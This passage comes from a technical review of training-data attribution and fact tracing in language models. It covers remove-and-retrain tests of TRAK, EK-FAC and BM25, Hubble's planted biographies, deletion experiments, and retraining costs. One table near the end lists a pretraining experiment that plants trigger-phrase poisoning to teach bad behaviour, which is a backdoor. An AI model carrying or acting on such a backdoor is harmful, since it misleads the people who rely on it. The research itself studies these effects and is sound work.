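| Grad-Dot, log-odds, top 10 tokens | 11 ± 1 | 16 ± 2 | 23 ± 2 | 18% | 7.7 |
| BM25 | 3 ± 1 | 5 ± 1 | 15 ± 5 | 76% | 2.4 |
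| All labelled proponents | 4 | 4 ± 4 | 9 ± 3 | 100% | 1.1 |

The gradient-based results are averages over eight seeds. The results for BM25 and the labelled proponents use three seeds at the largest removal size and two at the smaller ones, except that the labelled proponents have only one seed at 2,000.

The control models answered about 43 of the 50 facts. Models retrained without any of the labelled proponents still answered 38 or 39, so those documents were mostly unnecessary. Models retrained without the documents chosen by the best EK-FAC variant answered about 20, although that variant had removed only 28% of each fact's proponents on average. The labelled proponents were therefore often insufficient as well, since models failed with most of them still in the training data.

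The loss from removing the proponents is also less certain than "9 ± 3" suggests. With only three seeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 22 points, so the true effect could be zero. For BM25, the interval runs from about −6 to 37. For the best EK-FAC variant, which has eight seeds, it runs from 39 to 53, well above the proponents' interval.

### Why did TRAK do so much better in 2023?

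Removing the examples that TRAK, as published, identified as sources lowered the model's score by 8 points in 2026, compared with 24 to 34 points in 2023 after allowing for chance. Fewer examples were also removed in 2026 (11,522 against 17,914), but that is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because removing 11,522 examples in 2026 had no larger effect than removing 2,000.

A likelier reason is that Park and colleagues averaged TRAK's scores over ten models, each trained on a random part of the data, while Yu and colleagues used one model trained on all of it. When Park and colleagues tested TRAK on photographs of cats and dogs, averaging over 100 models instead of using one raised its linear datamodeling score from 0.096 to about 0.5.

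Averaging may matter here because of one factor in TRAK's formula. TRAK computes its gradients from log-odds, but then multiplies the score of each document $d$ by a weight that converts it back towards cross-entropy:

$$\tau(d,q) = (1-\bar{p}_d)\; s(d,q)$$

Here $s(d,q)$ is the rest of the score, and $\bar{p}_d$ is the average probability that the model gives to the correct tokens in the document. If the model has learned a document well, the weight is close to zero, and so is the score.

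Suppose a model predicts the missing word in a document with a probability of 0.99 if it trained on the document and 0.30 if it didn't. With one model trained on everything, the weight is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. With ten models, half of them trained without the document, the average weight is (0.01 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.355. So averaging over models trained on different subsets would keep the weight from eliminating the documents the model learned best.

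The 2026 results fit this explanation. When Yu and colleagues dropped the weight, the only change "log-odds" refers to in TRAK's case, TRAK's effect rose from 8 points to 40. In the 2023 tests on photographs, which used averaging, dropping the weight lowered TRAK's score from 0.499 to 0.391. The weight may therefore do harm only when there is a single model.

Yu and colleagues also departed from the 2023 method by scoring only the answer itself, ignoring the tokens that mark the beginning and end of every answer, which the model predicts almost perfectly. They list all these departures but didn't test them one at a time, so the role of averaging remains a good guess. "TRAK" can refer to procedures with very different results, so anyone who claims that it finds causally important documents should say how many models they used.

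### Are the labels incomplete?

Labelling errors could explain the small effect of removing the proponents, but only if the labels miss real sources, which then stay in the training data. Removing sentences that were wrongly labelled as stating the fact doesn't harm the test, since the real sources are removed at the same time. Some labels may be missing because T-REx was annotated semi-automatically and mostly covers literal statements, as Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge.

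BM25 provides a partial check for sources the labels missed, because it doesn't use the labels and can pick up a sentence that names the subject and object but that T-REx missed. The 11,522 sentences it retrieved included 76% of each fact's proponents on average, along with other sentences that share words with the query. The model lost 15 points when these were removed, compared with 9 when the full set of proponents was removed. That may mean BM25 found some unlabelled sources, but with three seeds for each result the difference could easily be chance. Removing BM25's results also left about a quarter of the proponents in place, which may have been enough to teach a fact with 230 of them. Neither study removed both sets together, which would have been a better test.

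Other experiments suggest that missing sources are a real problem. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), which studies how facts carry over from English to Persian, tested several levels of removal. Removing the sentences that name both subject and object didn't guarantee that the fact was absent, so the study mainly used a broader removal based on the subject. Removing a similar amount of text but keeping the evidence for the fact barely changed accuracy, so losing text in general doesn't explain the effect of the removal. In another set of experiments, Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents that search methods had identified as relevant, and the models learned less but still performed well above the baseline.

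Missing labels can explain why models kept the facts after losing every labelled proponent. They less easily explain why models lost about half of their correct answers when EK-FAC's choices were removed but most of the labelled proponents remained. That would require EK-FAC to have found unlabelled statements that mattered far more than the labelled ones. Park and colleagues also doubted that label errors could be the whole explanation, given the size of TRAK's lead.

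### Answers the model could infer or nearly knew

A model may combine two facts to produce a third. In Park and colleagues' example, one sentence says the largest pyramid is in Giza, and another says Giza is a city in Egypt. Neither sentence is labelled as a proponent for the question of which country has the largest pyramid, but a model that has learned both may answer it.

BM25 would often miss the second sentence too, because it doesn't mention the pyramid. A gradient-based method might find it. So inference could account for some of the gap between EK-FAC and BM25, but neither study tested this. Testing it would require identifying the intermediate facts and removing them along with the direct statements. Planting the two halves of an inference, as with Maren Oskild's memoir and the Tarvik town guide, is easier than searching Wikipedia for all the ways of inferring where a pyramid is.

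The model may also have almost learned many of the answers before fine-tuning. mT5's pretraining data included Wikipedia, and both retraining studies counted a fact as new if the model's first guess was wrong before fine-tuning. This is a weaker test than the top-three rule that Akyürek and colleagues used, because a fact could count as new even if the model's second guess was right.

In that case, fine-tuning would only have to move the right answer up one place, not teach the fact. Sentences about other people's birthplaces might do that by teaching the model what kind of answer the question calls for. The labelled sentences would then be unnecessary and sentences about other facts would matter, which fits both main findings.

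It also implies that, after a fact's proponents are removed, the model should still answer correctly much more often if the right answer ranked second before fine-tuning than if it ranked 500th. The data needed to check this must exist, but neither study reports the comparison.

### Documents that teach the pattern of an answer

The last column of the table gives some evidence about what the gradient-based methods removed. The best EK-FAC variant lowered accuracy by 46 points on the 50 facts and by 13.9 on related facts. EK-FAC with log-odds but without the limit to ten tokens lowered it by 44 and 15.3 points. On the 2,590 newly learned facts with other relations, no removal changed accuracy by more than 4 points.

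Yu and colleagues conclude that some of the highest-ranked examples teach a relation's answer pattern. For instance, a sentence saying that another composer was born in Ostrel may teach the model to complete "was born in" with a town. Park and colleagues' sentence about Bulgarians illustrates the same idea.

A simpler explanation would be that EK-FAC removed sentences stating the related facts themselves. This can't account for much of the loss. There are 5,797 related facts and only 11,522 removed examples, or about two for each fact. Removing about 230 proponents for each of the 50 facts cost only 9 points, so losing two or so should cost far less than 14. (One example can state several facts, but not nearly enough to change the conclusion.)

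To estimate how much of the effect is specific to the 50 facts, one can subtract the loss on related facts from the loss on the 50:

| Examples removed | Fall on the 50 facts | Fall on related facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, log-odds, top 10 tokens | 46 | 13.9 | 32 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 11.7 | 28 |
| BM25 | 15 | 2.4 | 13 |
| All labelled proponents | 9 | 1.1 | 8 |

EK-FAC and TRAK still have the largest effects after the subtraction, so damage to the relation as a whole doesn't fully explain their results. Proportionally, though, the proponents' effect is the most specific, with a loss on the 50 facts about eight times the loss on related facts, compared with a little over three times for EK-FAC. The sentences that state a fact seem to have a small effect on that fact and hardly any on others, as we would expect of a source.

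The subtraction is rough because Yu and colleagues didn't require the model to have learned the related facts by step 30,000, so control runs probably answer fewer of them correctly. If so, there were fewer right answers to lose, and a fall of 13.9 points is a larger share of them than it seems.

The average over related facts could also hide damage to other facts with the same answer. Akyürek and colleagues noticed that attribution methods tend to pick examples with the same answer as the query. The changed loss may strengthen this tendency, since in Yu and colleagues' benchmark it gave the highest scores to the tokens that match the query's answer. Suppose 500 training examples have "Tarvik" as their answer and 40 of them are about Oskild. Removing the other 460 could make the model less likely to answer "Tarvik" about anyone. It would then get the birthplaces of Oskild and other people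 born in Tarvik wrong, while its answers about people born in Ostrel would stay the same or improve. The average over all birthplaces would fall only a little, so the effect on Oskild would look specific to her.

Shared answers are common in this benchmark, whose 31,479 queries have only 2,266 different objects. One could test for the problem by removing random examples that have the right answer but aren't proponents, or by reporting separate results for related facts that do and don't share an answer with one of the 50. Without such a test, it isn't clear how much of the remaining 32 points reflects knowledge of the particular fact.

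Whether pattern-teaching documents should get credit depends on what the attribution is for. These documents are real causes of the model's answer, but they would be credited with Oskild's birthplace and thousands of others, which is little help to someone who wants to know where the model learned about Oskild. A larger fall in accuracy after retraining is therefore not always evidence of better fact tracing, so any remove-and-retrain test should also report the losses on related facts, as Yu and colleagues did.

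### One small model and fifty facts

Both studies fine-tuned mT5-small, a tiny model by current standards, on short exercises with a missing name. A model that learns facts in pretraining gets them from longer documents, mixed in with the rest of the training data, and has no earlier round of training that could have supplied the answers.

The standard errors in the 2026 table cover variation between seeds but not the choice of facts. If each fact is either kept or lost, a loss of 46% measured on 50 facts has a sampling error of about 7 points, more than twice the 3 points shown. The gap between EK-FAC's choices and the labelled proponents is too large for this error to matter, but the gap between EK-FAC (46) and TRAK with log-odds (40) could disappear with a different 50 facts. A larger sample of the 8,437 newly learned facts would reduce the error, although the removals for different facts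 would then overlap more.

The main result held in one repetition, which used different code, better controls and a different sample of facts (the two samples have different numbers of proponents). For this model and benchmark, it seems fairly safe to conclude that the labelled sentences are mostly not the ones fine-tuning depended on. How far this holds for larger models is unknown. It is also unknown for facts that appear only two or three times, because a sample with 230 proponents per fact provides little evidence about rare ones.

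### What co-mention labels are still good for

A defender of co-mention labels could reply that they answer a different question, namely which documents support the fact. Someone who reads that Maren Oskild was born in Tarvik may want to check whether it's true. The concert programme that mentions her birthplace is useful to that reader even if the model would have given the same answer without it, while a list of other composers born in Tarvik is no use even if removing it would have changed the answer. Park and colleagues accept this distinction, calling the search for a supporting text "fact tracing" and the search for what caused the output "behavior tracing". They say that ordinary search may be able to handle fact tracing.

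Labels of this kind are also easy to check, because a reader can see whether a sentence states the fact. The only way to confirm that a document EK-FAC selected caused an answer is to retrain the model without it, and the control runs show that even retraining can mislead if done carelessly.

In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, with 500 documents and 200 queries, BM25 took seconds on an ordinary processor. The job that computed EK-FAC took about 2.9 hours on one A100 GPU, and 39 hours with 5,000 documents. Unlike a retraining result, which applies only to one model and one way of training it, a label applies to every model trained on the same text.

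This seems a good defence of using co-mention labels to find evidence, but it doesn't justify using them to grade methods that claim to find causes. On FTRACE-TREx, BM25 was by far the best at finding labelled proponents, but the documents it chose affected the retrained model less than those chosen by any gradient-based method with the changed loss. Labels and retraining seem to have agreed better for the planted falsehoods in *DATE-LM*, which reports that attribution methods beat the simpler baselines both at finding the labelled documents and in the retraining test. That may be because a model has few other ways to arrive at an invented answer, while it may also arrive at a natural fact through pretraining, related facts and answer patterns.

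A company can use co-mention labels or a search engine to show a source next to each of its chatbot's claims, and users can judge the results. But it can't rely on deleting those sources to make the model forget a fact. In the 2026 experiment, deleting every labelled sentence and retraining would have left about 77% of the facts in place.

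## What have full pretraining runs shown?

The mT5 experiments fine-tuned a model whose pretraining data already included Wikipedia, so it may have answered from earlier knowledge after the labelled sentences were removed. A model trained from random weights can learn a fact only from the data used in that run. Few researchers have trained such models to find out where facts come from, because each run takes so much compute. In the two most informative cases, one group added documents to the training data and the other removed them.

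### Planting texts at random doses

*HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models from scratch. In each pair, the standard model learned from ordinary web text, and the perturbed model learned from the same text with book passages, biographies, test questions and other material added. The eight core models cover every combination of standard or perturbed data, 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, and 100 billion or 500 billion training tokens.

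The invented biographies are the closest thing in Hubble to planted facts. Each states a made-up person's nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and long random ID. Each text appeared in the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random, with fewer levels for the smaller sets of texts. About half of the texts stayed out of training, and about 2% went in 256 times. Because the choice was random, the number of times a biography appeared did not depend on how easy it was to learn.

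Wei and colleagues first deleted the 7,540 web documents containing passages that overlapped with the texts they planned to insert. They then placed each copy between two ordinary documents and trimmed the row back to its usual length. The inserted texts made up 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller corpus, so the two models in a pair trained on almost the same data for the same number of steps.

This design gives each biography two baselines, the zero-copy biographies in the same perturbed model and the same biography in the standard model. Suppose the standard model picks the right university 20% of the time, while the perturbed model does so 25% of the time for biographies that were not in its training data and 75% of the time for those that appeared 16 times. Then 50 points come from a biography's own copies and 5 from training on other people's biographies. The real models showed some spillover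 of this kind, since the perturbed ones gave unseen biographies a higher probability than the standard ones did.

Spillover between related documents can invalidate the zero-copy baseline. One of the inserted test sets, ELLie, asks about sentences with words left out, and many of its items share a first sentence. The draw put some of these related items in different dose groups, so a model could learn an item it had never seen from similar ones it had. Standard models scored close to zero on ELLie, while perturbed models scored above 50% on the zero-copy items. An experimenter who plants several related documents about Maren Oskild should therefore make one draw for the whole group rather than one for each document.

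### How many copies did it take?

One of the Hubble tests compares the probabilities a model assigns to inserted biographies with those it assigns to biographies left out. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every inserted biography got a higher probability than every one left out. All three models in the table were trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies of each biography | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
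|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B perturbed | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 8B perturbed | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8B standard (saw none of them) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

A single copy had almost no effect, which is consistent with Speck and Shepard's result for a single early copy. The larger model reached a similar score with about a quarter as many copies. The standard model stayed near 0.5 throughout, as expected.

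A model can complete a text from its training data without being able to produce the same facts from a shorter prompt. With 16 copies of a biography in its training data, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens almost always supplied the missing detail when the prompt contained nearly all of the biography. Its accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. In the extreme case of the random ID, the models could reproduce it when given the rest of the biography, but continued with a generic statement when given only the name.

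Most details were also harder to retrieve from a biography's opening when they appeared later in the text. This suggests that the models had stored much of the biography as a string of words. Given a person's name and nationality and a list of candidate occupations, the models chose the right one less than half the time, even at doses that made their other choices nearly perfect. Models can therefore learn some of a document's facts but not others, which is a reason to measure the effect of removing a document separately for each fact.

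### What varied wording changed

Wei and colleagues also trained a 1B and an 8B model on 100 billion tokens that included paraphrased biographies. For a biography assigned 64 copies, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote 64 different paraphrases, and a program checked that each one kept every detail.

The 8B model trained on exact copies picked the right detail 100% of the time when the prompt included the rest of the original biography, compared with 89% for the 8B model trained on paraphrases. When the prompt included only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better at high doses. This advantage depended on model size and on the form of the test. The 1B model trained on paraphrases failed when it had to write the details instead of choosing them from a list.

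The same two models were also trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with their answers. They scored no better than chance on the original questions. They might have learned answers from the paraphrases but been too poor at the format to pick the right letters. The standard 8B model with the same amount of training scored only 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

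### The same copies in a larger corpus

On nearly every task, recall rose more slowly with the number of copies in the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution. Sixteen copies, for example, amount to one for every 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and one for every 31 billion in the larger.

They conclude that the effect depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus. If that were exactly right, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 in the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. That is a large extrapolation from two corpus sizes. Training on the larger corpus also involved about five times as many weight updates, and they trained only one model for each combination of settings. But the direction of the effect seems reliable, since it appeared in many kinds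 of text.

The timing of the copies also mattered. In six further 1B models, all the copies appeared in one half or one quarter of training. The final model did not retain texts that appeared only in the first quarter. Copies confined to the last quarter left a stronger memory than the same number spread over the whole run. In tests during training, memory of the texts peaked after the last copy and then decayed. Leaving out the early copies would therefore have had almost no effect on the finished model, even though it had learned from them at the time.

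*Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises earlier work in which researchers added invented facts during pretraining. Each exposure to a fact slightly raised the probability the model assigned to it, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again.

### Removing the documents behind trivia questions

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues studied natural facts and removed documents instead of adding them. They found the documents with entity linking, which matches names in a text to entries in a knowledge base. They counted a document as relevant to a question if it named both the question's main entity and the answer. For example, the relevant documents for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" are those that mention both Dante and Florence.

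This co-mention label predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000. Rare questions aren't simply harder, because people given the background text for a similar set of questions did best on the rare ones.

To test whether the relevant documents caused the accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages. They grouped questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and sampled 100 questions from each group. Then they deleted every document relevant to any of these questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model from scratch on the rest.

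The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, both models did badly and the difference was small. The first model had little accuracy to lose on these questions, so the small difference doesn't show that the few documents were useless, and the experiment provides little evidence about rare facts.

The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues respond by reporting only the questions whose documents they deleted, but the general decline affects those questions too. The pattern across groups doesn't show how much of the drop came from the deletion, because a general decline would also appear mostly in groups that started with higher accuracy. A control group of equally well-documented questions whose documents stayed in C4 would have measured the general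 decline.

The decline is probably too small to explain the result. BLOOM's accuracy rose by roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. At that rate, losing a random 30% of them would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points. This is only a rough guide, because BLOOM is a different and much larger model.

### Why did removal matter here and not for mT5?

Deleting every labelled sentence lowered the fine-tuned mT5's score by only about 9 points, and the true effect may be zero. Yet an earlier model had already got those 50 facts right, so the score had more room to drop than it would on a random sample of trivia questions. The two experiments differ in several ways at once, which might explain the contrast.

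The number of documents may partly explain the difference between the mT5 and C4 results. The mT5 facts had about 230 labelled sentences each, while the clearest losses on C4 were for questions with far more documents than the rest. Much of the deleted text must have come from the documents for those questions, since a hundred questions with at most 1,000 documents each account for at most 100,000 documents, probably well under 1% of C4. Deleting the documents for the best-documented questions removed a large amount of text about well-known people and places.

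A second difference is the breadth of the label. In the mT5 experiments, researchers deleted single sentences that state the fact. Kandpal's group deleted whole web pages, including any other information about the subject on those pages. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* compares narrow and broad removal directly. Its 572-million-parameter models were trained first on English, then on about 60 billion tokens of Persian with different sentences missing. The test consists of 500 real facts, each with four wrong answers that are either close to the right one or drawn at random from the same relation.

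| Persian training text | Share removed | Accuracy, close alternatives | Accuracy, random alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without random unrelated sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Without sentences naming subject and object | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% |

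With close alternatives, training on the full Persian corpus added 20.6 points to the English model's score. Removing the co-mention sentences cut that gain by 6.6 points, about a third. Removing every sentence that names the subject cut it by 14.2 points, over two thirds. So labeling only the co-mention sentences misses much of the text a model learns a fact from, and labeling every sentence that names the subject catches more of it.

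Nadkarni and colleagues found the same with whole documents. They took early checkpoints (copies saved partway through pretraining) of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model, and repeated 150 to 500 training steps in which the model had learned certain facts. When they replaced the documents that name both a fact's subject and its object, accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always giving a relation's most common answer. When they replaced every document that names either one, the model didn't learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Each result is an average over five runs.

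The broader removal was coarse, replacing between 17% and 44% of the documents in that stretch. The narrower one left earlier co-mention documents in place, because the model had trained on them before the repeated stretch began. Kandpal's group removed such documents from the entire training run, which may be why their effect was clearer.

Earlier training is the third candidate, and the Persian experiment supports it as well. Of the facts it got right in English, the model still got 46–51% right in Persian with every Persian mention of the subject removed from training, when the subject appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times in the English text. For subjects with under 1,000 English mentions, it did little better than the untrained baseline. Evidently, a model can retain a fact that appeared often in earlier training when the new sources are removed, even in another language. mT5's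 task was easier because it didn't require transfer between languages.

But earlier training can't be the whole explanation. On facts the model got wrong in English, it scored 30.1% in Persian without the co-mention sentences and 24.4% without any mention of the subject. English knowledge can hardly explain that gap, so some of the signal probably came from the remaining Persian text. However, the gap is only about a dozen facts.

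The kind of question seems to matter less. Quiz questions are varied, while many of mT5's exercises share a relation and an answer, so patterns can help a model more on the exercises. In the Persian experiment, such patterns help more when the alternatives are random than when they are close. Removing the co-mention sentences eliminated 25% of the gain from Persian training with random alternatives and 32% with close ones. This difference is in the expected direction but small.

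Breadth and earlier training are therefore the best-supported explanations. Separating them would require training three models from scratch: one with only the fact-stating sentences removed, one with the whole documents removed, and one with the same amount of unrelated text removed.

### Removing a whole subject

If broad removal works better than narrow removal, one could go further and remove everything on a topic. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies this idea to safety, filtering pretraining data to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

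Filtering by subject avoids having to find every statement of every fact. It can also remove texts from which a model might infer an answer, such as Oskild's memoir and the guide to Tarvik, if the filter classifies them as on-topic. But it measures only the combined effect of removing a huge and mixed set of documents. If a model trained on the filtered data can't answer a question, we know that something in the set was needed, but not whether the model lacked a statement of the fact, background knowledge or familiarity with the vocabulary.

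Tampering could also measure removal, by testing how much further training a model needs to answer a question correctly. Two models may both fail at first, but one may recover the answer after a few examples while the other has to learn it from scratch. This test would also help with the mT5 puzzle, where the right answer may have ranked second among the model's answers all along.

Replacement text also needs to be chosen carefully, because filler that mentions the subject can have an effect of its own even if it states no relevant fact. In one version of the Persian experiment, neutral sentences replaced those that mention the subject, so the model still saw the name but learned nothing about it. Accuracy with close alternatives fell to 28.0%, below the 32.4% reached when the sentences were deleted. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* suggests that the repeated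 filler may have given the model a shallow idea of the name that weakened what it knew from English, or that the duplication itself did harm.

### From planted facts to natural ones

An 8B model needed only 16 copies of an invented biography to fill in nearly any missing detail. BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters, answered only a little over half of the trivia questions that had about 10,000 relevant documents. Taken at face value, these results imply that a planted document is hundreds of times as effective as a natural one.

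Most of that gap probably arises because the two numbers count different things. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of their relevant documents by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The tests also differ, since the Hubble prompt repeated the biography's own words, while a trivia question may resemble nothing in the training data. The Hubble models did much worse when given only a name. The number of copies needed to plant a fact is therefore a poor guide to the number of web pages needed to teach a natural one.

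Recall of a planted fact also depends more on the documents that state it than recall of a natural fact does, because a model may still learn a natural fact from pages that the label missed, by inference or from text in another language. The drop in recall from removing a planted fact's documents is therefore better read as an upper limit on the drop for a natural fact that the model knows equally well.

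For a single document, the exaggeration depends on the number of copies. Planted facts with few copies are a better model of rare natural facts, which the C4 experiment couldn't assess.

Hubble's biographies are less isolated than most planted facts. Wei and colleagues drew names, birthplaces and universities to suit each person's nationality, using real-world frequencies, but chose dates of birth, email addresses and IDs at random. Even the standard models could often guess a nationality from a name. Some of the recall of such details comes from ordinary web text, so the standard model's score is an essential baseline. Comparing how paraphrases, dilution and timing affect the guessable details and the random ones would be informative. If the effects were similar, there would be more reason to expect them in natural facts.

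In another part of Hubble, Wei and colleagues planted questions and answers from PopQA, a set of questions about the real world. They removed any verbatim matches from the corpus but left the ordinary sources of those facts, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a document about a fact the corpus already covers. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single planted copy raised accuracy. Accuracy also rose slightly on PopQA questions the models had never seen, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The test also used the same wording as the planted text. Planting the answers as ordinary prose, in varied wording and at random doses, would show how much of the gain comes from knowing the fact.

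## What does retraining cost at pretraining scale?

Neither Kandpal and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues repeated their pretraining runs with other seeds, and the likeliest reason is the cost.

### The formula

To process a token, a network multiplies a number by each of its weights and adds up the results, which makes about two operations per weight. In training it then works backwards through the same weights to calculate how each one should change, which takes about four more. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $6ND$ operations. An experiment repeats this for $K$ versions of the training data (such as with and without the planted documents) and for $R$ seeds per version:

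$$\text{GPU-hours} \approx \frac{6\,N\,D \times K \times R}{3600\,s}$$

Here $s$ is the number of useful operations that one GPU, the kind of chip used for most AI training, performs per second. The estimates below assume $4 \times 10^{14}$ for Nvidia's H100, about 40% of its theoretical maximum.

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formula gives $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 1.5 million seconds on one H100. That is about 420 hours. The other figures in this table are arithmetic of the same kind:

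| GPU-hours on H100s | 1B model, 100B tokens | 8B model, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 420 | 17,000 |
| Two versions of the data, eight seeds each | 6,700 | 270,000 |
| A datamodel with 1,000 subsets | 420,000 | 17 million |

Rental prices change often, so take a round $2 per GPU-hour purely as an assumption. The 16 runs would then cost about $13,000 for the smaller model and $530,000 for the larger one. The datamodel of the smaller model would cost about $830,000. (That assumes every run keeps the ordinary corpus and varies only the planted part. If each run trained on a random half of the whole corpus, it would take half as long.)

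Developers usually train larger models on more text. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, training compute grows with the square of the model's size, so retraining a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much compute.

Suppose a frontier model took $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train. Repeating that run would take about 350 million GPU-hours, or nearly five months on 100,000 H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, this single run with one seed would cost about $700 million, so anyone is unlikely to do it just to find out where a model learned a fact such as a composer's birthplace.

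### Reported costs

Real runs allow a check on the assumed speed. Dividing the operations in each run by the time it took gives the speed that each GPU achieved:

| Run | GPU | Reported GPU-hours | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble 1B, 100B tokens | A100 | 1,130 | $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Hubble 8B, 100B tokens | A100 | 7,620 | $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ |
| OLMo-2-1B-Exp, 210B tokens | H100 | 2,880 | $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ |

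The A100 is an older chip with about a third of the H100's maximum speed, so the Hubble runs were efficient. The last row is a 1.5-billion-parameter model from *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), trained for 15 days on eight H100s. Training ran at less than half the assumed speed, perhaps because the 15 days included pauses to test the model and change its training data. A small research group should probably double the H100 estimates.

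An estimate of the compute needed should also allow for runs that the paper doesn't report. Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 GPU-hours in all. They give no separate figure for the models trained on 500 billion tokens, but if those took five times as long as the models trained on 100 billion, the 21 released models account for about 126,000 GPU-hours. Preliminary experiments, evaluation and slower early runs presumably used much of the rest.

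The two 8B models trained on 500 billion tokens would have taken about 38,000 GPU-hours each, and together about 60% of the total for the released models. Training eight such pairs would have taken about 610,000 GPU-hours, three times the budget for the whole project. The lack of repeated seeds in Hubble therefore seems due to limited compute rather than an oversight.

### How many models did earlier datamodels need?

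Park and colleagues list the number of models behind the datamodels that they used for comparison with TRAK:

| Task | Models trained | Time on one A100 | Time per model | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 5,000 | 42 hours | 30 seconds | 0.20 |
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | 20,000 | 2,900 hours | 9 minutes | 0.34 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 30,000 | 8,750 hours | 18 minutes | 0.14 |

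Other tests on CIFAR-10 exceeded these counts, using datamodels fitted to as many as 300,000 models. The linear datamodeling scores are modest even with thousands of models, though they rise with more training runs.

Datamodels were feasible in these cases because each model took little compute to train. QNLI is the only language task in the table, and each QNLI run fine-tuned an existing model on 50,000 short examples. All 20,000 runs took about as long as training two and a half of the 1B Hubble models. If each had been a 1B pretraining run on 100 billion tokens, they would have needed about 8.3 million H100-hours in total.

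Planting reduces the number of models to train as well as the labelling effort, because the datamodel has to cover only the planted documents. One training run can also provide an observation for every planted fact.

### Many facts in one run

Measuring the removal effect for 1,000 planted facts by removing one at a time takes 1,001 versions of the training data, including the full one. With eight seeds per version, that is 8,008 runs. A crossover takes 16 runs. For the 1B model, this reduces the compute per fact from about 3,300 GPU-hours to 6.7.

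The training data have plenty of room for planted facts. A thousand facts with 16 copies of 100 tokens each take up 1.6 million tokens, or 0.0016% of a 100-billion-token corpus. Too much repeated text does hurt performance, and Wei and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this happened when repeated text made up more than 3% of the data. At 1,600 tokens per fact, 3% of this corpus would hold nearly two million facts.

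Natural facts are harder to combine because their documents are already part of the corpus. Kandpal and colleagues had to delete about 30% of C4 for a few hundred trivia questions, and deleting the documents for more well-documented questions would have made the second model worse overall.

An experimenter can also save compute by sharing part of training between the two runs. Runs with the same seed are identical until the first planted document. If all the planted documents appear in the last quarter of training, the experimenter can train the first three quarters once, save the model, and continue it with and without the documents. The pair then takes as much compute as 1.25 full runs instead of 2. However, the result applies only to documents that appear late in training, and in Hubble those were memorized more strongly than documents spread over the whole run.

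### Ten experiments at once

Bordt and Pawelczyk extended this idea from many facts to many unrelated experiments. They trained OLMo-2-1B-Exp, a modified version of the open model OLMo 2 1B, from random weights on 210 billion tokens. One training run contained ten experiments:

| Experiment | Tokens altered | Change to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | 26 million | Paraphrased texts about invented subjects |
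| Mathematical reasoning | 180 million | Synthetic school maths problems |
| Benchmark contamination | 106 million | Test questions with their answers |
| Memorization patterns | 246 million | Dialogues, most of them ending in unusual strings |
| Verbatim memorization | 1.1 billion | Exact copies of chosen passages taken out |
| Gaussian watermarks | 210 million | Random noise added to the model's numerical representation of the text |
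| Poisoning | 235 million | Text that teaches bad behaviour in response to a trigger phrase |
| Forgetting curves | 19 million | Whole batches replaced, to see how fast the model forgets them |
| MUSE-News | 152 million | Text from a benchmark for unlearning |
| Ordinary replacements | 1.5 billion | Ordinary text swapped for more of the same kind |

Together the experiments altered 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the training data. Of the new tokens, 2.6 billion were ordinary text from the same source, so only about 0.55% of the training data became text that the original model would not have read under a different shuffle of its corpus. The researchers made the same changes when training models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The effects generally grew with model size, so a null result in a smaller, cheaper model may not hold in a larger one.

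The comparison model required only about a tenth of a full training run, because the public OLMo 2 1B had started from the same initial weights and trained on the same batches, apart from the alterations. Bordt and Pawelczyk took its checkpoint from step 90,000 and trained it for a final 10,000 steps so that both models finished in the same way.

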